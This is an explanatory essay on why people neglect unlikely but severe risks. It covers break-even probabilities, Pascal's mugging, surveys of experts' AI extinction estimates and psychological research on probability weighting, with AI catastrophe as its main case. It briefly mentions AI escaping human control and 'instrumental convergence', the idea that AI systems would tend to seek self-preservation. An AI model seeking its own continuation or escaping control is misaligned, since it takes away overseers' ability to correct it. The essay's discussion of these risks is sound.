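# Why people do not act on unlikely but severe risks, and why few warn others about them, with AI as the main case

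## When a small chance of disaster justifies a costly precaution

People, companies and governments often put off precautions against unlikely dangers that would do very great harm. These low-probability, high-consequence risks include severe earthquakes, pandemics, dam failures and nuclear accidents. In recent years many scientists have added to this list artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control or gives a few people the means to kill millions. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied why precautions against such dangers come late, and why people who see one coming so often don't warn others.

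Only some of this delay is a mistake. Nobody can guard against everything, and money that a government spends on one remote danger can't be spent on another, or on schools. To say that people "fail" to act, we need a standard for when they should have acted. The usual standard comes from decision theory and takes one line of arithmetic.

### Expected loss and break-even probability

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A precaution that would remove the danger entirely is worth buying when it costs less than the expected loss. If p is the probability, L the loss and C the cost of the precaution, the condition is p × L > C, or p > C / L. The ratio C / L is the break-even probability, above which the precaution saves more than it costs on average.

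Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $2 trillion loss. The break-even probability is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. If the real chance of disaster is 2%, the expected loss is $40 billion, four times the price, so the government should buy the precaution. But there is a 98% chance that the disaster would not have happened anyway, in which case the $10 billion will have prevented nothing. The government's opponents will then call the money wasted, and the facts will support them.

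The purchase looks better over many repetitions. Protecting against a hundred separate dangers of this size would cost $1 trillion and prevent, on average, two disasters worth $4 trillion. But no government will see the results of all hundred. If it buys ten such precautions, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten disasters would have happened even without them. It would have to buy 35 to be more likely than not to prevent at least one disaster.

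Precautions rarely remove a danger completely, and this raises the break-even probability. If the $10 billion removes only a quarter of the risk, the break-even probability rises fourfold, to 2%, and the government in the example has no reason to prefer either choice. A potentially ruinous loss lowers the break-even probability, because people sensibly pay more than their expected loss to avoid one they could not recover from. That is why they buy house insurance even though insurers profit from it. A society has the same reason to pay extra to avoid a loss that would end it.

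### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the formula, C / L shrinks as L grows. Price put this reasoning into a slogan because he wanted scientists and editors to recall it as readily as "correlation is not causation". Some institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

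Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had warned managers that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures expected, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA officials. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers for the same inquiry, and they put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

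Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the editors could not have had the near-certainty needed to dismiss the danger, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set it aside. He does not claim that the editors had the probability wrong.

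This seems right, but the slogan leaves out C, the cost of the precaution. Investigating a danger costs far less than stopping an industry. A $10 million inquiry that would uncover the $2 trillion danger in time to prevent it is worth paying for if the danger's probability is at least about 1 in 200,000. A $500 billion precaution against the same danger requires a probability of at least 25%. Someone can therefore consistently accept Price's low bar for investigating AI risk and oppose a moratorium. People on both sides of the public argument tend to conflate whether to investigate the risk with whether to impose a moratorium.

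### Reasons to hold back

A break-even calculation is only as reliable as the probability that goes into it. NASA's managers and engineers gave risk estimates a thousandfold apart for a vehicle that had already flown 24 missions, and advanced AI has no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that experts give substantially different answers when survey designers reword the question. It also reports that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, accepts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody can model its future the way scientists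 model the climate. A sceptic can fairly object that a 5% estimate produced by polling is not a measurement of the risk.

One answer is that nobody can avoid guessing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the group's long-running survey of AI researchers argues that a government that decides to rush or regulate a technology has already assumed some view of the benefits and harms. This is true, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. It helps more to ask whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If they run from 1% to 20%, the $10 billion precaution is worth the money at every one of them, and the disagreement over the exact figure can wait. If they run from 0.001% to 5%, the disagreement matters a good deal. Even then, being unsure of the probability is not a reason to treat it as low. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 4% are equally likely to be right should act as if the chance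 were about 2%.

Precautions can also cause harm. Bengio discusses two examples from AI: slower research would delay medical advances, and a slowdown in the democracies alone might give China a military lead. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death, and he points out that an AI outside anyone's control would not respect borders. Both replies depend on the risk from AI being large, which is in dispute. The expected harm from a precaution is part of its cost. If the $10 billion measure brings a 1% chance of causing a separate $1 trillion loss, its real cost is $20 billion and its break-even probability doubles to 1%.

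A government may also be able to wait and learn more before acting. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a one-year study costing $1 billion would show for certain whether the 2% disaster is coming, and the government could still take the $10 billion precaution afterwards. Acting now costs $10 billion. If the disaster can't strike during the study, waiting costs $1 billion plus a 2% chance of spending $10 billion later, an expected total of $1.2 billion. Waiting is then much cheaper. But if more than about 22% of the danger falls within that year, the expected loss during the delay outweighs the saving.

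Waiting therefore makes sense when the danger is distant, when someone is actually studying it, and when the precaution will still be available once the study is done. Bengio doubts that the first and last conditions hold for AI. He argues that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly all mental work, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. If he is right, a government might reasonably delay the expensive measures but would have to start on the slow ones now.

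### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula p × L sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored, and this has worried philosophers. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance the victim gives him of telling the truth, the stranger can name enough deaths to make the expected loss from refusing greater than the loss of five dollars, so a victim who strictly minimizes expected loss has to pay.

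Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 for a coin game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to play. The obvious difficulty is where to set the threshold, and the reference article *Pascal's mugging* describes a less obvious one. A 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe per century is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignores anything below one in a billion would worry about the risk over the century but ignore it in every minute. The natural fix is to judge the whole risk over the period that a decision covers. People wear seatbelts throughout a lifetime of driving, even though the risk on any one trip is tiny.

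Other defences of ignoring the mugger keep more of the standard theory. Rethink Priorities argues in *An epistemic defense of rounding down* that evidence is too coarse to fix a very small probability precisely, so rounding it to zero can be reasonable. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, adapt an old objection to Pascal's wager. The wager is the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics replied that many other gods are just as possible and might punish that belief. Similarly, there are many possible muggers, and someone who keeps the five dollars might receive equally improbable rewards.

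Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the unpopular view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is big enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. Wilkinson calls this view "fanaticism". He admits that it is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments uses a series of trades. Most people would give up saving one life for certain for a 99% chance of saving ten. They would presumably then take a 98% chance of saving a hundred, and so on. After a thousand such trades the probability is about 1 in 23,000, and further trades can make it as low as anyone likes. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades, though each looked like a good deal, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

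Another response is to cap how much value can count. Wilkinson replies that the right choice today might then depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, since those lives would count toward the cap. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defends this argument against two critics. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas find troubling results both for "timid" theories, which turn down such gambles, and for "reckless" ones, which accept them. They also extend the problem from prizes to losses.

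Nobody has settled this, but for most practical purposes nobody needs to, because the puzzle cases involve probabilities like one in a billion or far less. An argument for refusing the mugger five dollars does not carry over to a 2% risk. Someone who dismisses a warning about AI as a Pascal's mugging assumes the probability of disaster is tiny, which is the very point people disagree about.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

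The most quoted estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is 5%. This was the median answer in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Bengio cites the 5% median to argue that taking precautions against AI is not a case of Pascal's wager, because the probability of disaster is not tiny.

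Newer estimates vary with the question and with who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel polled in May and June 2026 about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress, the median AI expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the medians were 1% and 10%, so the 2030 estimate was about twelve times higher than under slow progress.

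For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. However, Saeri and colleagues' definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction.

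Individual researchers give much higher and much lower estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent ones. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, another of the field's best-known scientists, at below 0.01%. Some people on its list mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human control, so their estimates aren't strictly comparable.

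Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked, and people who attend an event about a danger tend to be worried about it already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject a version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' figure.

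Critics suspect that something similar inflates the researchers' own 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the subject also had a median of 5%. That last result is evidence against the idea that a worried minority drove the figure, but it would also be expected if people simply say 5% when they have no idea. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

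In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not use probabilities. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers to name their single biggest worry, and only 3% named a threat to human existence. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came well ahead. Of the 4,260 researchers in their sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. This result can be consistent with the 5% median, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

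Familiarity with the arguments may explain part of the split. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts it surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether reading more would make them worry more or whether they haven't read more because they find the worry implausible.

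Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objects to classing AI as an unlikely danger. In his view, hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is "really small". He holds that people do real damage when they fall back on "pay attention even if the chance is tiny", a habit he blames partly on embarrassment. Most people regularly hear, often from someone selling something, that they should act on some remote possibility because the stakes are huge. They have learned to ignore such appeals, so this one could lead them to dismiss the danger from AI too.

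Soares has the facts mostly right about AI researchers, whose median answer is ten times the break-even probability in the $10 billion example, but less so about forecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which the sceptical group, mainly people with strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, against 20% for the worried experts. As evidence of the damage, Soares has offered anecdotes from meetings with politicians and many warm endorsements of his book, which are suggestive but far from a test.

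AI still fits the definition of a low-probability, high-consequence risk for most of the people surveyed, because the definition requires only that the harm will probably not happen. It does not fit for Williams, who expects the worst unless governments or companies change course. Even a low estimate can imply a large expected loss. The expert panel's 0.08% by 2030, the figure for slow progress, comes to at least 640,000 lives. Whether that justifies a particular precaution depends on how much of the risk it would remove and what it would cost, and polls of this kind don't measure either.

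### Not believing, not acting, not telling

People can fall short of the standard in different ways. Imagine three households below an old dam that engineers give a 2% chance of failing. The Smiths don't believe the engineers, or have never really absorbed the figure. The Browns believe it but have neither moved nor bought insurance. The Joneses believed it, sold their house and left without warning the neighbours.

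A better report from the engineers might change the Smiths' minds, but it wouldn't affect the Browns, who already accept the one they have. The Joneses are the strangest of the three because they moved away without warning their neighbours. Moving house takes far more money and effort than giving a warning, so it takes a much greater danger to justify. Since the Joneses thought the dam dangerous enough to leave, doubt about the danger can't have been what kept them quiet.

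## How people judge small probabilities

People who ignore one rare danger are often badly frightened by another. In the 1980s, homeowners in parts of New Jersey were extremely hard to persuade to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Some of the same people worried a great deal about barrels of low-level radioactive waste from a nearby factory that once made radium watch dials. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987) suggested that some of them would probably have been safer living in a tent among the barrels than sleeping in their basements.

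Psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes exaggerate small chances and sometimes ignore them. Neither tendency alone explains how these homeowners behaved, since they did not test for radon but did not forget about the barrels. The useful question is when people exaggerate a small chance and when they ignore it.

### Why a 1% chance can count as 4%

The usual starting point is prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued in *Prospect Theory* that people choose as if they had replaced each probability with a "decision weight", which measures how strongly an outcome sways them. The weight is not a belief about the odds, so someone can know that a chance is 1% and still act as though it were 4%.

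The standard formula for these weights comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. For losses it is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the probability, w(p) is its weight, and g is a number that sets how far the weights stray from the probabilities. If g were 1, every weight would equal its probability. For losses, g is about 0.69. With p at 0.01, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042, and the bottom is about 1.05, so the weight is about 0.04. A 1% chance of a loss therefore counts as much as a 4% chance should. At the other end of the scale the distortion reverses, and a 90% chance counts as only 77%.

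Someone with these weights would pay about $1.60 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40, although the expected loss is 40 cents. They would also buy a precaution against a 1% danger even if its break-even probability were as high as 4%. Tversky and Kahneman thought this overweighting might help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

The rarer the event, the more the formula exaggerates its probability. It gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 about 17 times its proper weight, and a chance of 1 in a million about 72 times. This implies that people should be very eager to insure against rare disasters, but many people at risk of floods or earthquakes refuse to buy cover.

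### Learning the odds from experience

In nearly all the experiments that support prospect theory, the experimenter told people the odds, but people are seldom told the odds in everyday life. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure follow. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the facts.

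To test the difference, Hertwig and colleagues offered 100 students in Israel a set of choices for small sums of real money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what came up before choosing one to play for real. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of the students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who pressed the buttons.

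The median student in the second group pressed 15 times in all, about seven times per button, and a one-in-ten event fails to appear in seven presses almost half the time. In another of the choices, which offered a 10% chance of a prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Such luck strongly affected the choice between losses. Twelve students had seen the 32-point loss less often than its odds would predict, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, six gambled. Recent presses also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

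One fair objection to calling this underweighting is that a student who never saw the big loss didn't know it existed, so he wasn't giving it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace this objection to Fox and Hadar, who attribute the whole effect to unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino argue that people neglect rare events more than unlucky samples can explain. The dispute matters for psychology but less for a household below an old dam, because thirty years without a flood will make the dam seem safe whether the family has misjudged its experience or has had too little of it.

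### Paying nothing or paying too much

People also ignore risks when they know the exact odds, so experience can't be the whole explanation. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Someone who buys insurance to avoid ruin should do the opposite. One explanation in the paper is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold, in effect treating the risk as zero.

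Ignoring risks below some threshold of probability can be reasonable, because people face more small risks than they have time to weigh. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show that even a careful insurance buyer may have such a threshold, because finding out the true odds takes time or money. Suppose a homeowner would need to spend a weekend, worth $300 to her, to learn her real flood risk, and she expects the answer to save her at most $200. She would reasonably skip the research, and she may then turn down a policy that would have been a bargain.

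McClelland and colleagues studied the threshold with real money. They gave economics students in Colorado a $10 stake and let them watch 100 red and white poker chips go into a bag, so everyone knew the odds. A white chip earned each student $1, while a red chip cost each uninsured student $4. Before every draw, eight students bid for four insurance policies. The four highest bidders each paid the fifth-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the insurance was worth to them.

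When the chance of a red chip was 20% or more, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, the expected loss was 4 cents and the average bid was about two and a half times that. But hardly anyone bid close to this average. More than a quarter of the bids were zero, while the positive bids averaged more than three times the expected loss. The split remained when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, which made the expected loss 40 cents. The most common bid was then $1, and the next most common was zero.

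Their explanation has two steps. People first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about, and those who decide that it isn't bid zero. The others start from the full loss and adjust downwards, because the loss probably won't happen, but they stop a little too soon. If L is the loss and p its probability, the bid B of someone in this second group is

B = pL + b(L − pL)

where b is the fraction of the distance that they fail to cover. McClelland and colleagues estimated b at only 0.023. With a 1% chance of losing $4, a bidder ought to come down from $4.00 to $0.04. Stopping 2.3% short of the full distance leaves the bid at 13 cents, more than three times too high. With a 20% chance, the same slip turns a correct bid of 80 cents into 87 cents, which nobody would notice. A small and constant error in adjustment can thus produce a huge exaggeration of rare risks and almost none of common ones.

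At a 1% chance of loss, about 74% of students made a positive bid, and those bids averaged roughly 3.3 times the expected loss. Including the students who bid nothing, the average was about 2.4 times the expected loss, which looks like moderate overweighting. McClelland and colleagues argue that prospect theory's curve describes no typical person at such low probabilities, since it averages people who don't care with people who care too much.

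They found a similar split outside the laboratory, among people who lived near a landfill in California. One group thought the site was about as dangerous as consuming saccharin, an artificial sweetener, while another compared the danger to smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. House prices had fallen further in neighbourhoods with a larger share of worried residents. The two groups also found each other hard to understand, because those who saw no danger thought the fuss would only lower property values, and the worried residents couldn't see how anyone could think about money at such a time.

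Students bidding a few cents are a weak guide to how people treat real disasters, but the same split appears when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Training may matter more than the size of the stakes. When Camerer and Kunreuther ran insurance markets with business students who had studied expected value, prices stayed near the expected loss even for rare events.

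The students also changed their minds about insurance while the odds stayed the same. The experimenters had secretly fixed the order of the draws, and no red chip appeared in the ten rounds at 1% odds. The share of students who bid for insurance rose from 60% to about 80% over those rounds, as if they thought a red chip was becoming due. In a 50-round experiment, fewer and fewer students bid as the white chips kept coming. When a red chip appeared in round 33, bidding dropped at once, presumably because students thought a second one unlikely so soon, and then climbed.

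McClelland and colleagues concluded that people near low-risk waste sites are better off ignoring the risk. Doing so was cheaper in their experiments. Someone who paid $1 for insurance in each of 100 rounds spent $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, and many of the regular buyers went broke. But the advice depends on people being able to survive the loss and on experts being right that the risk is low, so it would be bad advice for a family living below a dam with a 2% chance of failing.

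### When the outcome is frightening

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotion makes people concentrate on the bad outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect.

The best-known evidence is from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to get out of it. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The payment rose by 43% when the shock became 99 times as likely. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the payment rose from about $1 to $18 over the same range. People would therefore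 pay much more to avoid the shock than the penalty when the chance was 1%, but less when it was 99%.

One reason may be that people picture a shock the same way at either probability. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue more generally that people's feelings when they decide can differ from their considered view of the danger. For example, someone may agree that flying is safer than driving but still drive because flying frightens them more.

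In a similar test, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Students who read a plain description offered an average of $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, so the average fell only to about a quarter for a risk one-tenth as large. Other students read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", and their averages hardly differed, at $250 and $211. Most groups had fewer than 20 students, which makes the exact figures unreliable, but the pattern matches that of the shocks.

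Anger, like fear, can affect how people judge a risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a 1998 experiment in which Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman compared reactions to radon and to nuclear waste. People felt much more threatened by the waste, and were more willing to act, even when the risk and its consequences were identical. The source of the risk affected their reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in its size. Nobody is to blame for radon, which comes from the ground under one's own house, whereas somebody else puts nuclear waste there. This explains much of how the homeowners in New Jersey behaved.

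People who neglect probability may panic about a small risk, but Sunstein points out that they may also treat a risk as nonexistent when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. If the probability has little effect on how people react, their reaction depends on whatever else is present, and they ignore a danger that arouses no feeling. The degree of neglect can also vary. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to spend money or waiting time to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. Frequent flyers bear the burden of every extra precaution, so they have a reason to ask how much it reduces the risk.

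### Six biases that leave people unprepared

*Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) describes six types of error that lead people to prepare too little for disasters.

| Bias | The tendency | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | To look only a short way ahead when comparing costs and benefits | A homeowner won't pay to raise her house above flood level, because the bill comes now and the flood may be decades away |
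| Amnesia | To forget past disasters too quickly | The share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then steadily declines |
| Optimism | To underestimate the chance of loss | A family in dry hills assumes that a wildfire would miss their house |
| Inertia | To keep things as they are when unsure | People go without flood insurance because the standard home policy leaves it out |
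| Simplification | To attend to only some of the facts | Coastal residents think of a hurricane as wind and overlook the flooding |
| Herding | To copy what others do | A family stays put during a tsunami warning because the neighbours are staying |

Sunstein's earthquake example shows how a recent event can briefly raise a danger above the threshold. Kunreuther and Meyer would rather design around these habits, because they don't expect to cure people of them. For instance, standard home policies could include flood cover and let people opt out, so that inertia would keep them insured. To deal with myopia, they suggest a long-term loan for flood-proofing with yearly payments smaller than the saving on insurance premiums, so that the owner saves money in the first year.

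The list is more useful for planning than for explaining what people do. The biases overlap with one another, and Kunreuther and Meyer count it as optimism when people ignore a disaster because its probability is below their level of concern, which is the threshold described earlier. With six biases to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits any failure after the event. The list also covers only half of the New Jersey puzzle, because it is meant to explain why people prepare too little. At least one of the biases, herding, could just as easily make people rush to buy gas masks.

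### The number of victims

People have trouble weighing the size of a harm as well as its probability. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling. Someone who calculates gives more weight to a harm as it grows, while someone who goes by feeling reacts strongly to the first victim and only a little more to the next thousand. Psychologists call the second pattern scope insensitivity. Together with probability neglect, it means that a vivid danger can arouse much the same concern whether it threatens ten people or ten million, and whether its probability is 1% or 0.001%.

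In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants agreed that extinction would be the worst outcome and that it should be prevented. But most thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% to everyone dead. Some philosophers have argued the reverse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

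Most participants probably judged the first 80% of deaths to be a greater loss than the remaining 20% because they left out the future, not because of scope insensitivity. Anyone who counts only the people alive today should give the same answer, since 80% is four times as many deaths. When Schubert and colleagues prompted people to think about long-term consequences, or asked about the extinction of an animal species, more of them judged extinction to be uniquely bad. So most listeners will probably hear a warning about extinction as a warning about a very large disaster, unless the speaker explains what would be lost afterwards.

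### A danger nobody has experienced

*Large Risks with Low Probabilities* (Tyszka and Zielonka, 2017), a collection of studies on flooding in Poland, lists the size of the loss, experience, the search for information and emotion among the factors that determine whether people overestimate or underestimate a small chance. The experiments suggest that people tend to neglect a danger if they have lived near it for years without harm and nothing they can see or smell reminds them of it. They are even more likely to neglect it if learning the odds takes effort. They are more likely to be alarmed when they hear about the danger from someone else and can easily picture it, especially if the picture is horrible or another person is to blame. Visible precautions can also increase alarm. McClelland and colleagues found that fences and workers in protective suits made people near waste sites more afraid.

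A catastrophe caused by AI has features of both kinds of risk. Nobody has lived through one, so people know about it only from description, much of it frightening, which should produce alarm. But anyone who uses a chatbot at work sees every day that nothing terrible happens, much like the students who pressed a button seven times and never saw the big loss. The systems are often helpful and give no outward sign of danger, and working out how likely a disaster is would take far longer than a weekend.

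People will most likely split over AI risk as the insurance bidders did, with many giving the danger no thought and others thinking about it constantly. Disagreement among experts might shift the balance. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that when the odds were ambiguous, fewer people bid nothing and the rest offered more than they did when they knew the exact odds. That experiment was about insurance, so it is limited evidence about AI. A split in opinion about AI also doesn't prove that either side is reasoning badly, because people who weigh thin evidence carefully can still reach very different conclusions. But the split does suggest that publishing a more precise probability would change few minds. People who consider the risk too unlikely to worry about would go on ignoring it, and those who are already frightened are responding mainly to how bad the outcome would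 be.

### Stating the risk over a longer period

If people dismiss a risk because its yearly probability is very small, one remedy is to state the probability over a longer period. A house on a flood plain with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰), the length of many mortgages. Over a 70-year lifetime, the chance is slightly more than half. Kunreuther and Meyer recommend restating risks this way to counter optimism, though they put the chance over 25 years at more than 1 in 4, when it is about 22%.

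McClelland and colleagues tested the idea with their bag of chips. They told one group that the chance of a loss was 1% per round and about 22% over 25 rounds, and let them bid for insurance covering all 25. Another group bid separately in each round. Added together, the separate bids came to 6.5 times the expected loss, while the bids for the whole block came to 0.86 times, which is much closer. In the next 25 rounds, the figures were 8.5 and 0.63.

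The longer period thus eliminated the very high bids, but it overcorrected somewhat, and many people now bid well below the expected loss. In this experiment, the restatement did not help people who were already paying too little. Other evidence is more favorable to restating risks this way. McClelland and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which people were more willing to wear seat belts after considering the risk over a lifetime of driving. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments on insurance with high stakes. Stating the chance of loss over a longer period led more people to protect themselves, and the effect lasted when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the result each time. Very long periods helped less than the higher stated probability would suggest, because people became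 less sensitive to it.

McClelland and colleagues measured how much people would pay, while Chaudhry and colleagues looked at whether people bought protection, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. A flood agency that wants more households to buy insurance has reason to quote the 30-year figure, but shouldn't expect it to persuade everyone.

Stating a risk over a longer period also has limits. A yearly risk of one in a million is only about 1 in 14,000 over a lifetime, which most people would dismiss just as quickly. McClelland and colleagues suggest quoting the chance that somebody in a family or neighbourhood will suffer the harm, but they call this speculative. The flood calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is a reasonable approximation for many rivers but not for AI, because AI systems change every year. A forecaster therefore has to estimate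 the risk from AI over 30 years directly instead of calculating it from the risk over one year.

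## The gap between believing in a danger and changing one's life

The Browns, who live below the old dam, accept that it has a 2% chance of failing, yet they have neither moved nor bought insurance. Many smokers likewise expect cigarettes to shorten their lives, and many people who call AI a threat to humanity still go to work and pay into a pension. Sometimes such people don't believe what they say, as critics tend to conclude. But people also fail to do things they fully intend to do, and there is nothing useful a private person can do about some dangers.

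### From intention to action

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments to measure how much behaviour changes when intentions do. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group, then compared the two groups' later behaviour. Random assignment matters because people who strongly intend to do something often do it already.

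On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

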